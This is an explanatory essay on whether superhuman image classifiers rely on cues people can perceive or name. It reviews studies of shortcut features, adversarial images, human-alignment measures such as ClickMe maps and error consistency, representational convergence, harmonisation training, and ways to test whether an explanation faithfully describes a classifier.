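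Wang, Oramas and Tuytelaars (2021), in *Towards Human-Understandable Visual Explanations*, tested which kind of cue a network would use. They marked 10,000 photographs of faces in two ways, darkening rows of pixels by a tenth in a regular pattern and placing a white square of 15 by 15 pixels somewhere on each picture. The network had to tell these from unmarked faces, and either mark was enough to do so. It scored 100%, and its attention heatmaps covered large parts of the face and background but hardly ever the square (an overlap of 0.00 on a scale from 0 to 1).

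The researchers then smoothed away the fine detail and trained a network on the filtered pictures. Accuracy was 99.8%, and the heatmaps moved to the square, with an overlap of 0.27. This shows that a network can rely on a cue that people hardly see even when an obvious one is available. However, the earlier network may have used the row pattern because it covered nearly the whole picture, while the square covered less than half a percent, rather than because the pattern was fine.

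Wang and colleagues did this to prepare for a real problem, telling photographs of faces from computer-generated ones. The generated faces differ from real ones in their high frequencies, and heatmaps for an ordinary network highlight almost the entire face, which doesn't help a viewer. They therefore filter the images so that the network must use something people can see. This may be sensible for teaching people to spot fake faces, but the resulting explanation is of a different classifier and doesn't show what the network trained on unfiltered faces uses.

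Backgrounds are one kind of shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in one collection of images but has no lasting connection with it. The thistle is a shortcut if photographers happened to like goldfinches on thistles. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, mention an extreme case in which researchers marked the CIFAR-10 images of each class with a single telltale pixel. Networks learned to classify the images by that pixel and ignored everything else. *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) still describes shortcuts as a common source of high accuracy, and argues that training against them often lowers accuracy on images like those in the training set. It argues this in general terms and gives no measurements of current classifiers.

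There is some evidence from 2026 that classifiers use things in images that people do not. EVA-02 often repeated ImageNet's wrong labels, so it must have responded to something that made those labels likely, though nobody has identified what. The 2025 results on texture suggest that the old contrast between networks and people was overstated and that newer designs have changed it further. None of these studies tested the leading multimodal models of 2026 for their use of texture, fine detail or backgrounds, so findings from older convolutional networks may not apply to them.

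### Can people guess what a network will answer?

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested whether people can recognise the cues in adversarial images when asked to look. If they can, those cues are less foreign to people than they seem. The study comprised eight experiments, most with 200 people each. In most of the experiments, participants saw images that had led a network to a surprising answer and had to guess that answer.

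Many of the images were abstract patterns that a network had confidently labelled as objects. One was a golden blob labelled "bagel". Others looked like television static, and the rest were altered digits, photographs with a patch of noise in one corner, and computer models of objects with a misleading surface. Zhou and Firestone reported how many people agreed with the network more often than chance would predict. Dujmović's team later reanalysed the data and calculated how often people agreed on average:

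| Images | Participants' choice | People above chance | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract patterns | Network's label or a random one | 98% | 74% | 50% |
| Abstract patterns | Network's first or second choice | 91% | 62% | 50% |
| Abstract patterns | 48 labels, guess the network's | 88% | 10% | 2% |
| Abstract patterns | 48 labels, "What is this?" | 90% | 10% | 2% |
| Television static | Eight images, match one to a label | 81% | 29% | 12.5% |
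| Altered digits | Nine other digits | 89% | 16% | 11% |
| Photographs with a noisy patch | Network's label or a random one | 87% | 73% | 50% |
| Objects with a misleading surface | Network's label or a random one | 83% | 60% | 50% |

The two measures give very different impressions of how closely people agreed with the network. With 48 labels to choose from, a person who agreed with the network on two of the 48 images counted as above chance. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that 45% of blindfolded participants would have met that threshold. Of the 335 people who chose among 48 labels, none agreed with the network on as many as half of the images.

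People did agree with the classifier more often than chance, and Zhou and Firestone offer a plausible explanation. People distinguish between looking like something and being that thing, as when a cloud looks like a dog, but a classifier with a fixed list of labels can't express the difference. The golden blob looks more like a bagel than like most other things on the list, so "bagel" is a reasonable answer for anyone who has to choose.

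Dujmović's team thought that people were mostly ruling out labels by colour or rough outline. To test this, they showed people ten of the abstract patterns with labels for objects that all shared an obvious feature with the image. For example, a glowing orange curve that the network had labelled "volcano" came with the alternatives "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". Agreement with the network fell from 49.8% with random alternatives to 28.5%, where chance was 25%. The network had picked its label from 1,000 with over 99% confidence, so it must have responded to something more specific than an orange curve.

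They also made new static-like images to fool two ImageNet networks, and people agreed with the networks' labels on these at chance level. Another set had 20 images to which ten networks gave mostly the same labels with high confidence. Two networks picked at random agreed on more than 90% of these images, while a network and a person agreed on about 10% when the alternative labels were well chosen. The networks share some way of responding to these images that people lack.

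Zhou and Firestone accepted that people cannot decipher every adversarial image. They doubted that anyone could find the gibbon in the altered panda, and they blamed eyesight. The changes are often too small for a monitor to display, so people's failure is little evidence about the concepts they use to classify what they do see. Dujmović and colleagues replied that eyesight cannot be the main reason in general, because networks also fail when someone changes an object's colour or turns it to an unusual angle, and people can easily see both changes. They argued that networks often rely on things that "humans can see but ignore". Each side seems right about its own examples, and "adversarial image" is too broad a category to have one explanation.

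Veerabadran and colleagues found that even very small changes to images slightly affect people's judgments. In one experiment, 389 participants saw two versions of the same photograph, such as an omelette. The team had altered one version to raise a network's score for an unrelated class, such as "cat", and the other to raise the network's score for a different class. Participants then had to say which version looked more like one of those two classes, such as which omelette looked more like a cat, with no time limit. Even when no pixel had changed by more than two steps on the 255-step brightness scale, they chose the version altered towards the class in question on 52% of trials. A network that had not been used to make the images did so on 85.3%.

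The effect was only two percentage points above chance, but it was statistically reliable and grew with the size of the changes. Whether a signal is too faint for people is therefore partly a matter of degree. However, a small influence on a forced choice is far from recognising a feature, and people who make the right choice 52% of the time could not use that impression to check an explanation.

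### Real features and artefacts

Buckner thinks that non-robust features might be artefacts, patterns that the processing itself creates but that are still useful for prediction. They would then be a third kind of pattern, distinct from accidents of the training set and from patterns that are informative about the object. His main example is a lens flare, the streaks and discs that appear in a photograph taken towards the sun. A viewer can use the flare to work out where the sun was, but the discs were not in the scene, and a different lens would have produced different ones.

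He also gives an example from his own life. When he lived in Germany, sunlight flickering through the trees of one forest gave him a visual migraine, a jagged arc that spreads across the field of view. He never had one anywhere else in the country, so the arc perfectly predicted that he was in that forest, even though it was not a property of the forest.

A non-robust feature could be a joint product of the photograph and the way the network processes it. Using it would not be an error, since it does predict the label. But someone who took it for a newly discovered property of gibbons would be wrong, like someone who mistook a lens flare for a spaceship.

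Buckner warns equally against dismissing a feature because people cannot perceive it. Many birds have a fourth type of colour-sensing cell and see contrasts in plumage that look uniform to us, and those contrasts may decide whether a mating display succeeds. They are real properties of the feathers. (An ordinary photograph records only three colours, so a classifier has no access to a bird's fourth one.)

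To tell real features from artefacts, he recommends checking whether very different methods find the same feature, and whether changing the feature changes anything else about the object. The mislabelled training sets offer some evidence on the first check. Ilyas's team used one network to make the pictures and trained networks of five designs on them. The designs that learned most from the pictures were also fooled most often by the original network's adversarial examples, which suggests that they had picked up similar features. But all of them were image networks trained in much the same way, so they could share an artefact.

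An artefact may be easier to explain than a real feature that we can't perceive. "Lens flare" is now an ordinary human concept because people worked out where flares come from and learned to recognise them. Buckner cites a similar case from image-generating networks, which used to produce faint checkerboard patterns. Researchers traced the patterns to the step size of one operation and found ways to remove them. If researchers found the origin of a non-robust feature, they could explain the feature by its cause even if people could not see it.

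### When do human concepts run out?

Human-interpretable explanations can, in principle, include cues that people see but ignore. If a classifier relies on the thistle, "it was sitting on a thistle" is a true explanation in plain words. The practical difficulty is that somebody has to think of testing for that cue. The same is true of knit texture, colour and viewing angle.

A faint signal is harder to explain in human concepts, because people have to be able to recognise a concept, and they can't recognise what they can't see. But some faint signals can be described exactly. Anyone could understand "some rows of pixels are a tenth darker than the others" and check it by enlarging the picture or measuring the pixels, even if they would miss the pattern by eye. Nobody has such a description for the pattern that makes a classifier label a panda as a gibbon. People can see that pattern when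 it is made stronger, but it looks like coloured noise. Existing human concepts fail to explain it more because it has no known simple form than because it is faint.

When a classifier adds up many weak cues and each cue has a name, the main difficulty in explaining it is length. In the model with 10,000 cues, a person who could keep track of 100 of them would be right 58% of the time, and 74% with 1,000. She would need about 6,800 to do as well as with shape alone. A shortened list would therefore leave out the cues that make the classifier more accurate than she is. Real classifiers give some cues much more weight than others, so a short list might work better for them than in this model, where all cues count equally.

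The model also shows a gap in the reasoning of Ilyas and colleagues, who call non-robust features "brittle and (thus) incomprehensible to humans". The average of the 10,000 cues is extremely brittle, yet one sentence describes the classifier: it adds up the cues and checks whether the total is positive. A person can't, however, take in the 10,000 numbers that determined how it classified a particular image. Their conclusion holds best for a feature that is the sum of very many parts, none of which people can see or name. The panda's pattern may be such a feature. But if Gorton and Lewis are right that its parts are ordinary features, an explanation could still use familiar words, though it would be extremely long.

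## Do classifiers become less like people as they become more accurate?

If higher accuracy makes classifiers less like people, human concepts might explain each new generation less well than the one before. Researchers measure a model's similarity to people, called human alignment, in different ways. Some check whether the model and people make the same errors, others whether they rely on the same regions of an image or find the same images similar. Whether alignment falls as accuracy rises depends a good deal on which measure they use.

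### Arguments for and against convergence

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that neural networks are converging on one way of representing the world, whatever their design and training data. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things. On this view, photographs and sentences are like shadows of the same reality, and a network that learned enough from either would learn to represent that reality.

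They expect this partly because the more tasks a network has to do, the fewer representations suit all of them. Larger networks are also more likely to be able to express the best representation. A very large network could still settle on a needlessly complicated one, but deep networks tend towards simple solutions, and Huh's team thinks this tendency grows with size. By the same reasoning, networks should become more like brains, which have to make sense of the same world. One of the team's examples is that language models trained only on text represent colours in roughly the arrangement in which people perceive them.

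One way to measure convergence between two networks is to take a photograph, such as one of a goldfinch, and list the ten photographs that each network represents most similarly to it. The score is the share of photographs that appear on both lists, averaged over many starting photographs. Huh and colleagues applied a score of this kind to 78 vision models. The models that did well on a wide range of visual tasks represented images similarly, while weak models differed from the strong ones and from each other. The team also compared vision models given pictures from Wikipedia with language models given the captions. Better language models matched the vision models more closely, but the score reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1. Huh's team left open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

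Freiesleben and König doubt that networks arrive at human concepts by this route. People share concepts partly because they have to talk to each other, and nothing in a classifier's training requires that. People also use what they see for many different tasks, whereas a network that only has to label images can often rely on shortcuts. Even a unit that responds to wings may not have the same role in the network that wings have in a birder's reasoning. Researchers can switch off such a unit in a bird classifier with little or no effect on how the classifier labels birds with different wings.

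The two sides disagree less than this suggests. Huh and colleagues concede that their argument covers only systems that must do many tasks, and that a special-purpose system may do best with shortcuts. A network trained only to choose among 1,000 labels is a special-purpose system. Consistent with this, they found that CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions, showed more agreement with language models than other vision models did, but lost some of that agreement after further training on ImageNet labels.

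CLIP also weakens the point about communication, because it learns from captions that people wrote for other people to read. It therefore picks up some of the distinctions people find worth mentioning. Freiesleben and König's argument applies best to classifiers that learn from labels alone.

### Are networks converging on each other?

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that larger networks can score as more similar even when they have nothing in common. With some measures, two unrelated layers score above zero, and the score rises with the number of units in them. Researchers also tend to report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper networks have more pairs, so they are more likely to get a high score by chance. To correct for both problems, Gröger's team repeatedly shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged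 to their images, recalculated the score each time, and counted only similarity above the shuffled scores.

They then repeated the comparison on 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model. One common measure, CKA (centered kernel alignment), uses the similarities between all the images at once. Its correlation with the language model's ability was 0.86 before the correction and 0.45 after it. For the nearest-neighbour score, the correlation stayed near 0.85. Chance contributes little to that score. With ten neighbours among 1,024 images, two unrelated layers would share about 1% of them, so 0.16 is low but well above chance.

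Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks increasingly agree on which images are neighbours, but not on how close the neighbours are. However, *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) argues that the trend towards agreement beyond close neighbours may have disappeared because of how the team corrected for choosing the best pair of layers, so whether such a trend exists remains an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the measures differ in what they compare, as well as in whether they cover close neighbours or all the images.

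*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the more basic objection that similar internal structure is not enough to show that two models represent the same thing. For example, two networks might both place goldfinches next to siskins, one because both birds have yellow plumage and the other because both appear on thistles in the photos.

These tests compared networks with each other, and networks could become more alike without becoming more like people. In one respect, this seems to have happened. Ten networks gave mostly the same labels to Dujmović's fooling images, but people rarely chose those labels.

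### Monkey neurons and human clicks

In *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) compared networks directly with primates. They tested hundreds of networks from a public library that covers about ten years of computer vision. All had been trained on ImageNet's labels, at least in the last stage of training. They compared the networks' multi-label accuracy with that of the people Shankar and colleagues had tested. 111 networks (30%) scored within the margin of error of the human score. Four (1%), all from the EVA family that includes EVA-02, outperformed people.

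The first comparison used recordings from neurons in the inferotemporal cortex of monkeys, a late stage of the visual system that is important for recognising objects. Researchers give a network the same pictures the monkeys saw, fit a linear formula that predicts each neuron's response from the activations in one layer, and test it on pictures they did not use for fitting. The network's score is that of its best layer.

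Networks predicted the neurons' responses better as their accuracy on ImageNet rose to about 70%, where they explained about half of the variation in those responses. Above that accuracy, their predictions got worse. A second set of recordings, from monkeys looking at different spots in natural photographs, showed the same rise and fall. EVA-02, a network from 2023, predicted neurons no better than MobileNetV3, from 2019.

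The second comparison was with people and used ClickMe, an online game in which players highlight parts of a photograph to help a network name the object as quickly as possible. Averaged over many players, the highlights show which regions people consider important. Linsley and colleagues compared these averaged highlights with attribution maps for the networks. The best match came from a ResNet50 trained to withstand adversarial examples, whose maps captured about half of the variance in the human maps. Networks more accurate than this one matched the human maps much less closely.

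An earlier study from the same group, *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022), gives a better idea of the size of the gap. It compared 84 networks with the ClickMe maps and expressed each result as a percentage of the agreement between two halves of the human players. DenseNet121 came closest to people, at 38%. ConvNeXt, the most accurate network (85.8% top-1), scored only 22%, the same as a network with 63% accuracy. A single map made by averaging all the human maps, which mostly highlights the centre, did at least as well as half of the networks when used for every photograph.

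People mostly highlighted the faces of animals and the working parts of tools, such as the blade of a shovel, while networks relied more on the surroundings. Linsley and colleagues describe the strategies of the most accurate networks as "often inscrutable", but their examples include background textures and watermarks, which are as easy to name as the thistle under a goldfinch. Global image statistics, another of their examples, are closer to a sum of many weak cues.

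### How solid is the decline?

The turning point of 70% is far below human accuracy, so networks started becoming less like monkeys long before any of them outperformed people. Between 70% and human accuracy, they became worse models of the primate visual system as they corrected ordinary mistakes that people do not make. The decline alone is therefore not evidence that superhuman performance requires an unfamiliar way of processing images.

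The researchers' trend lines also exaggerate the pattern. The lines follow the networks that no other network beats on both accuracy and similarity to primates. Beyond its peak, such a line must slope downwards even if accuracy and similarity are unrelated, because any network that was both more accurate and more similar would replace the ones it beat. The evidence is therefore how far the most accurate networks score below the peak, as with ConvNeXt's 22% against DenseNet's 38%.

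The ClickMe comparison depends on how researchers make a network's map. Linsley's team used smoothed maps of gradients, which measure how sensitive the network is to each pixel. Training against adversarial examples tends to produce gradients that look more meaningful to people. The adversarially trained ResNet50 may have come first partly for that reason, and not only because it relied on the same parts of the object as people do.

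The human maps are indirect too. They record what players thought would help the game's network, VGG16, which is an older convolutional design. The players may have learned to highlight what VGG16 could recognise, which would favour other networks of its generation. Fel's team could partly check this, because an earlier version of the game paired two human players on 200 images. Those results showed the same trade-off, as did an experiment in which 199 people had about half a second to decide whether a partly hidden photograph showed an animal.

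Predicting neurons with a fitted formula can also hide real differences between models, because the fitting adjusts each model to resemble the data. Avitan and Golan (2025) examined this problem for human judgments in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*. They fitted 20 vision models to 4.5 million choices by people who saw three pictures and picked the odd one out, then used one of the models to simulate answers. When they fitted all 20 models to the simulated answers, the model that had produced them matched them best less than 80% of the time, even with millions of answers. Small differences between networks in how well they predict neurons may therefore mean little, but a decline across a large collection of networks is harder to dismiss.

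Nobody knows what causes the decline. Linsley and colleagues tested whether design and training accounted for it. Among the less accurate networks, higher accuracy and more training data went with better predictions of the neurons. Among the more accurate ones, nothing they tested, including the number of parameters, the type of network and the variety of the training data, explained the differences in prediction. Every network had trained on ImageNet, and that training could have made them less similar to primates, as it made CLIP less similar to language models. The most accurate networks may also have learned more of ImageNet's labelling errors, as EVA-02 did. However, the team found similar reversals when they measured accuracy on harder versions of the test, so fitting the labels cannot easily explain the whole decline.

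### Errors on distorted images

Comparing errors gives a more favourable result. In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) tested 90 people in a laboratory and 52 networks on the same 17 sets of images, made up of sketches, silhouettes and photographs with noise, blur and other distortions. People saw each image for a fifth of a second, followed by a noise pattern that cut short further processing, and then chose one of 16 categories, such as "chair" or "dog".

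For years, such distortions had confused networks far more than people. By 2021 the best networks scored higher than people on most of the 17 sets, although the people saw each picture only briefly and might have done better with more time. The amount of training data mattered most. The most robust networks had trained on 14 million to about a billion images, compared with 1.2 million in the ImageNet competition.

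Equal scores do not mean equal errors, so Geirhos and colleagues also measured error consistency. Suppose a person and a network each label 95% of the images correctly. If their errors were unrelated, both would be right on 90.25% of the images and both wrong on 0.25%, so they would agree in this sense on 90.5%. Error consistency, written κ, is the agreement beyond that level as a share of the most that was possible:

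κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If the two agree on 95% of the images, κ is (0.95 − 0.905) / 0.095, or about 0.47. A κ of 0 means they share no more errors than chance would produce.

Networks made different errors from people but mostly the same errors as one another, even when they had learned in different ways. More training data often made their errors more like people's, though not on every set of images. This is the main evidence that scale can increase human alignment, and Linsley and colleagues accept that the errors of more accurate networks have come to resemble ours. Two people's errors do not match closely either, with κ at about 0.39 on this type of test in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues, 2026).

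Error consistency has an awkward property for classifiers that outperform people. A classifier that makes fewer errors than a person cannot share all of hers. Suppose the person is wrong on 5% of the images, and every image the classifier gets wrong is one that she gets wrong as well. These are the highest values κ can take:

| Classifier's error rate | Highest possible κ |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1.00 |
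| 3% | 0.74 |
| 2% | 0.56 |
| 1% | 0.32 |

A classifier could process images exactly as a person does, but with fewer lapses, and its κ would still fall as it improved. Some divergence on this measure therefore comes from outperforming people, and we can't infer from it whether the classifier uses unfamiliar cues.

This limit does not apply to maps of important regions. A superhuman classifier could rely on the same part of a dog's face as a breeder and get more information from it. It could also rely on the background and still make much the same errors as people.

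### Ignoring a blur and noticing it

Scoring well on different measures can also require opposite abilities. In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Humans?*, Hernández-Cámara, Jaén-Lorites and colleagues (2025) tested vision transformers, which are networks built on self-attention. They used 25 photographs, each distorted in 24 ways at five strengths, and human ratings of how much each distorted version differed from the original. They calculated the distance between a network's internal representations of the two versions, and checked whether larger distances went with larger rated differences.

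Overall, the more accurate classifiers were less like people. Larger networks agreed less with people, as did networks trained more times on the same images. Training on ten times as many different images made hardly any difference. Agreement also fell when training included more artificially altered copies of each image, a common way to make classifiers more reliable.

This can be consistent with the results on distorted images, because the two tests measure different abilities. A classifier should label a blurred goldfinch "goldfinch", so training encourages it to represent the blurred and sharp photographs in nearly the same way. That helps it recognise the bird but makes it worse at judging how blurred the photograph is. People can do both, because recognising the bird doesn't stop them from seeing the blur. A classifier that discards the blur would become more like people at recognising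 distorted images and less like them at judging the distortion. This would explain the effect of the altered copies, but the two studies used different networks, so nobody has shown both changes in a single network.

Adversarial training has similarly mixed effects. In tests by Geirhos and colleagues, networks trained more strongly against adversarial examples classified more by shape, as people do. But the same training made them more vulnerable to ordinary distortions, and rotating the images by 90 degrees cut their accuracy by 50%. It is hard to say whether such networks are more like people overall.

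Cai, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics of the human visual system?*, found similarly mixed results when they tested 45 large models on simple patterns, such as stripes and spots, for which vision scientists have measured the limits of human sight. None of the models they examined matched the human pattern of sensitivity to faint stripes closely, and many tended to be less sensitive to low contrast than people are. The models were better at reproducing how a busy background hides a faint pattern. DINOv2, which learns from images without labels, came closest to people overall. Cai and colleagues take this as a sign that large vision models are starting to align with human vision at this level, but they compared kinds of models and did not test whether alignment rises with size.

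### What if a network learns more than labels?

A network that learns only to assign labels can discard anything that doesn't affect the label. Chang Ortega and colleagues tested whether a different training goal would make it more like people. They trained one network design on a mix of two goals. The discriative goal is to give the right label for an image. The generative goal is to estimate how probable the image is, which requires the network to learn what images normally look like. A number α sets the balance, from 0 for labels only to 1 for images only. Everything else stayed the same, including the size of the network and the data for each task.

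They compared the networks with people on six tests, including ClickMe, error consistency under distortions, and judgments of how glossy a surface looks. On every test, a network trained on a mixture of objectives was closest to people, often with α around 0.5. So networks of the same size, trained on the same data, can differ in how closely they match people because their training objectives differ.

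An earlier comparison by Muttenthaler and colleagues (2023), which used the odd-one-out choices that Avitan and Golan later built on, suggests the same. Chang Ortega and colleagues report that in it, the training goal and the dataset mattered more than the network's design for how well a model predicted people's judgments. According to Avitan and Golan, the two best models were a network trained to match images with text and an ordinary classifier trained on labels. The classifier's ranking shows that training on labels does not always make a network a poor match for people, at least when researchers can fit it to human data.

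The images a classifier receives also matter, not only its goal. Chang Ortega's team cites work from 2026 in which blurring an ordinary classifier's images reproduced part of the human-like behaviour that others had credited to generative training. The blur leaves the classifier only coarser cues.

These results count against the idea that accuracy alone determines how humanlike a network is, but they don't settle whether a network could be both superhuman and closely aligned with people. The experiment with mixed goals used a fairly old convolutional design, and training with the extra goal took so much computation that the team had to use compressed images for ImageNet.

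### Training a network to look where people look

Fel and colleagues tried to remove the trade-off directly, with a method they call harmonisation. During training, the network receives a penalty for wrong labels, as usual, and a second penalty when its attribution map differs from the human one:

total penalty = label error + λ₁ · Σᵢ ‖*M*ᵢ − *H*ᵢ‖ + λ₂ · Σ *w*²

*M*ᵢ is the network's map and *H*ᵢ the ClickMe map for the same photograph, both at level of detail *i*. The comparison covers several levels, from fine to coarse, so a network can make progress by finding roughly the right region before it gets the details right. The researchers put both maps on the same scale and keep only the regions of above-average importance. The last term, a common part of training, discourages large weights *w*. λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each added term counts.

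The team harmonised four networks of different designs, including a ResNet50 and a vision transformer. Each became more similar to people on the ClickMe maps, as expected, since it had trained on such maps. Each was also more accurate than the same network trained on labels alone, a gain that Fel (2024) calls surprising in *Sparks of Explainability*. Linsley and colleagues report that harmonised networks also predicted the activity of monkey neurons better and reacted to adversarial attacks more like people. These results matter more than the ClickMe score because the networks were not trained to achieve them.

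These four networks could therefore become more accurate without becoming less like people. They had learned to use surroundings and watermarks that they did not need. They may have improved because the human approach is better for recognising objects, or simply because the maps showed them where the object was in the photograph, which a label does not. If the second explanation is right, the gain should shrink for networks trained on enough data to locate the object without the maps.

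None of the harmonised networks was more accurate than ConvNeXt, and the networks that outperform people in Linsley's comparison are from a later generation. Harmonising one of those would be a better test. If it kept its lead while relying on the regions people use, the lead could not depend much on the background, though this would not show what the network used within those regions. If the lead disappeared, some of it must have come from regions that people neglect.

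Fel changed the networks because attribution maps had turned out to be of little use to people in complicated cases. If a model reasoned more as people do, its maps might make more sense to them. As with the filtered faces, this explains a new classifier and not the original one, but people can use the new one instead if it is at least as accurate.

But harmonisation needs people who know where to look, so there are no trustworthy human maps for a medical task that no expert can do. If experts highlighted the regions they normally examine, the second penalty would draw the network towards those regions and away from any other regions that contain the answer.

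## What makes an explanation faithful when the model's categories may not be ours?

Experts who don't know where to look in an image can't tell whether an explanation of the classifier is right, only whether it sounds right to them. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, because anyone who understood a model well enough to grade an explanation of it would not need the explanation. They were writing about language-processing systems, but the point matters even more for classifiers that outperform people, since a true explanation of such a classifier may sound odd to the people grading it.

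They also object to judging explanations by their usefulness to users. They imagine a program that highlights random meaningful words in a text when the model's answer is right, and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

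Jacovi and Goldberg found no agreed way to check whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it accurately describes the model's reasoning. Researchers may check whether an explanation predicts the model's outputs, identifies their causes, or could replace the model. An explanation can pass one of these checks and fail another.

### Predicting, finding causes and replacing

Prediction is the easiest to measure. If the explanation is itself a small model, such as a list of rules for telling goldfinches from siskins, researchers can run it on many photographs and count how often its label matches the classifier's. They call this share the explanation's fidelity. If the explanation is a heatmap or a sentence, people can look at it alongside the photograph and guess the classifier's label.

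An explanation can predict every output and still be wrong about the cause. Suppose every goldfinch in the test photographs has a red face and sits on a thistle, and no other bird has either feature. A rule about red faces will always match the output of a classifier that detects only thistles. To find out which cue the classifier uses, researchers have to change the image, for instance by painting out the thistle, and see whether the label changes.

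Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, turned this idea into a definition that would work for images too. Suppose an explanation implies that a certain change will alter the model's score by Δ*ŝ*, and the score actually changes by Δ*s*. The explanation passes if

|Δ*s* − Δ*ŝ*| ≤ ξ

for every change in an agreed set, where ξ is the largest error one is willing to tolerate. If an explanation credits the wing bar with 3 points of a goldfinch score, then removing the wing bar should lower the score by about 3. The team, from the company Guide Labs, adds that the model must have met such changes in training. Otherwise its reaction may have little to do with how it handles normal inputs.

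They also distinguish the effect of a feature from its name. A feature labelled "sports" might also carry information about gender. The explanation would correctly predict the effect of turning the feature down, but it would mislead anyone who took the label literally. Similarly, we might call a feature "gold wing bar" because it responds to wing bars in the photographs we checked, although it also responds to a feather texture that decides the hard cases. Turning the feature down would not expose the mistake, because someone would have to think of testing gold bars without the texture.

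The idea of replacing the model comes from an online discussion in 2019. Chris Olah had suggested that researchers might one day translate a neural network into readable code, perhaps as long as the core of the Linux operating system, that would be faithful to the network. In the comments on evhub's post *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), the cryptographer Wei Dai asked whether "faithful" meant that the code gave identical outputs for every input or only that it "captures all of the important elements". Gabriel Goh, who worked with Olah at OpenAI, replied that exactly identical outputs were nearly impossible because computers round numbers. He proposed that the readable network should be able to replace the original "with no impact on final accuracy". He accepted rounding weights or deleting those that made no difference, but he wasn't interested in readable approximations.

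Goh's standard is demanding, but a total accuracy does not show which images a model gets right.

### A stand-in that misses every superhuman answer

Imagine that a person and a classifier label the same 1,000 photographs, each of which has one correct label:

| | Person right | Person wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Classifier right** | 880 | 70 |
| **Classifier wrong** | 20 | 30 |

The classifier labels 95% of 1,000 photographs correctly, and the person labels 90% correctly. A simple stand-in gives the same label as the classifier on 93% of the photographs, but the 70 on which they differ could be exactly the 70 that the classifier gets right and the person gets wrong. The stand-in would then match the classifier on every photograph except those where the classifier outperforms the person, and its accuracy would be 88%, lower than the person's.

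Even a stand-in that copied the person's answers, and contained no information about the classifier, would match the classifier on at least 88% of the photographs. It would reach 91% if the two also made the same mistakes on the 30 photographs that both get wrong. Here are four possible stand-ins:

| Stand-in | Matches classifier, all 1,000 | Own accuracy | Matches classifier, the 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
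| Copies the person | 88–91% | 90% | 0% |
| Differs only on the 70 | 93% | 88% | 0% |
| Differs equally often on all kinds of photograph | 93% | 88–89% | 93% |
| Differs on 35 of the 70, but corrects 35 of the classifier's mistakes | 93% | 95% | 50% |

The stand-in in the last row meets Goh's definition because it has the same accuracy as the classifier, but it fails on half of the 70 photographs that make the classifier superhuman. If it only had to match the classifier's accuracy, with no limit on how often the two differed, it could fail on 50 of the 70. Real stand-ins are unlikely to offset these failures so neatly with correct answers elsewhere, but nobody would notice a smaller offset without checking the 70 separately.

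Researchers who want to explain why a classifier outperforms people therefore have to measure faithfulness on those images separately. Jacovi and Goldberg similarly recommend treating faithfulness as a matter of degree and measuring it for particular kinds of input, since an explanation may be good enough for some inputs and not for others. They also warn against using correct labels in such tests, because an explanation should also account for a model's mistakes. In this example, the correct labels serve only to select the 70 photographs. The stand-in still has to match the classifier's answers, and it should also do so on the 20 photographs that only the person gets right.

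The 70 photographs that the classifier gets right and the birder gets wrong are also the best ones for testing whether people can predict the classifier's label from an explanation. On the other 880 that the classifier gets right, the birder could predict its label by identifying the bird herself, without reading the explanation. On the 70, her own identification is wrong, so she needs the explanation or a lucky guess.

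A group of 70 photographs may be too small for a precise result. If a stand-in matches the classifier on 56 of them, the true match rate could be roughly 70% to 90%. It would also be better to keep only the photographs that people still get wrong with a field guide and plenty of time, since the other errors may be slips or forgotten labels. The usual tests of explanations average over all images rather than examining this group separately.

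### Removing parts of the image

Researchers often check an attribution map with a deletion test, in which they blank out the map's highest-ranked pixels first and record how quickly the classifier's score drops. An insertion test starts with a blank or blurred image and restores the highest-ranked pixels first. If the map is good, the score should fall quickly in the deletion test and rise quickly in the insertion test.

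However, a photograph full of grey holes is unlike anything the classifier was trained on. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) measured how much this matters by replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks of the same design, trained on photographs damaged in this way, reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels still contained most of the necessary information, so the original network must have failed mainly because the images were so unlike its training data.

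Hooker's team therefore proposed a test called ROAR (remove and retrain). They remove the pixels that a map ranks highest in each training and test image, train a new network on what is left, and measure its accuracy. The more the accuracy falls, the better the map. Several common kinds of map, including plain gradients, did no better on this test than a random ranking.

But retraining replaces the model the map was supposed to explain. Suppose a classifier uses a fine feather pattern, and the map correctly highlights it. Once the pattern is removed, a new network may learn to use the bird's shape and do just as well. ROAR would then score the map poorly even though the map was right about the original classifier. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the test uses a different model, and they remove pixels in several steps so that a late drop in accuracy can reveal such substitute features.

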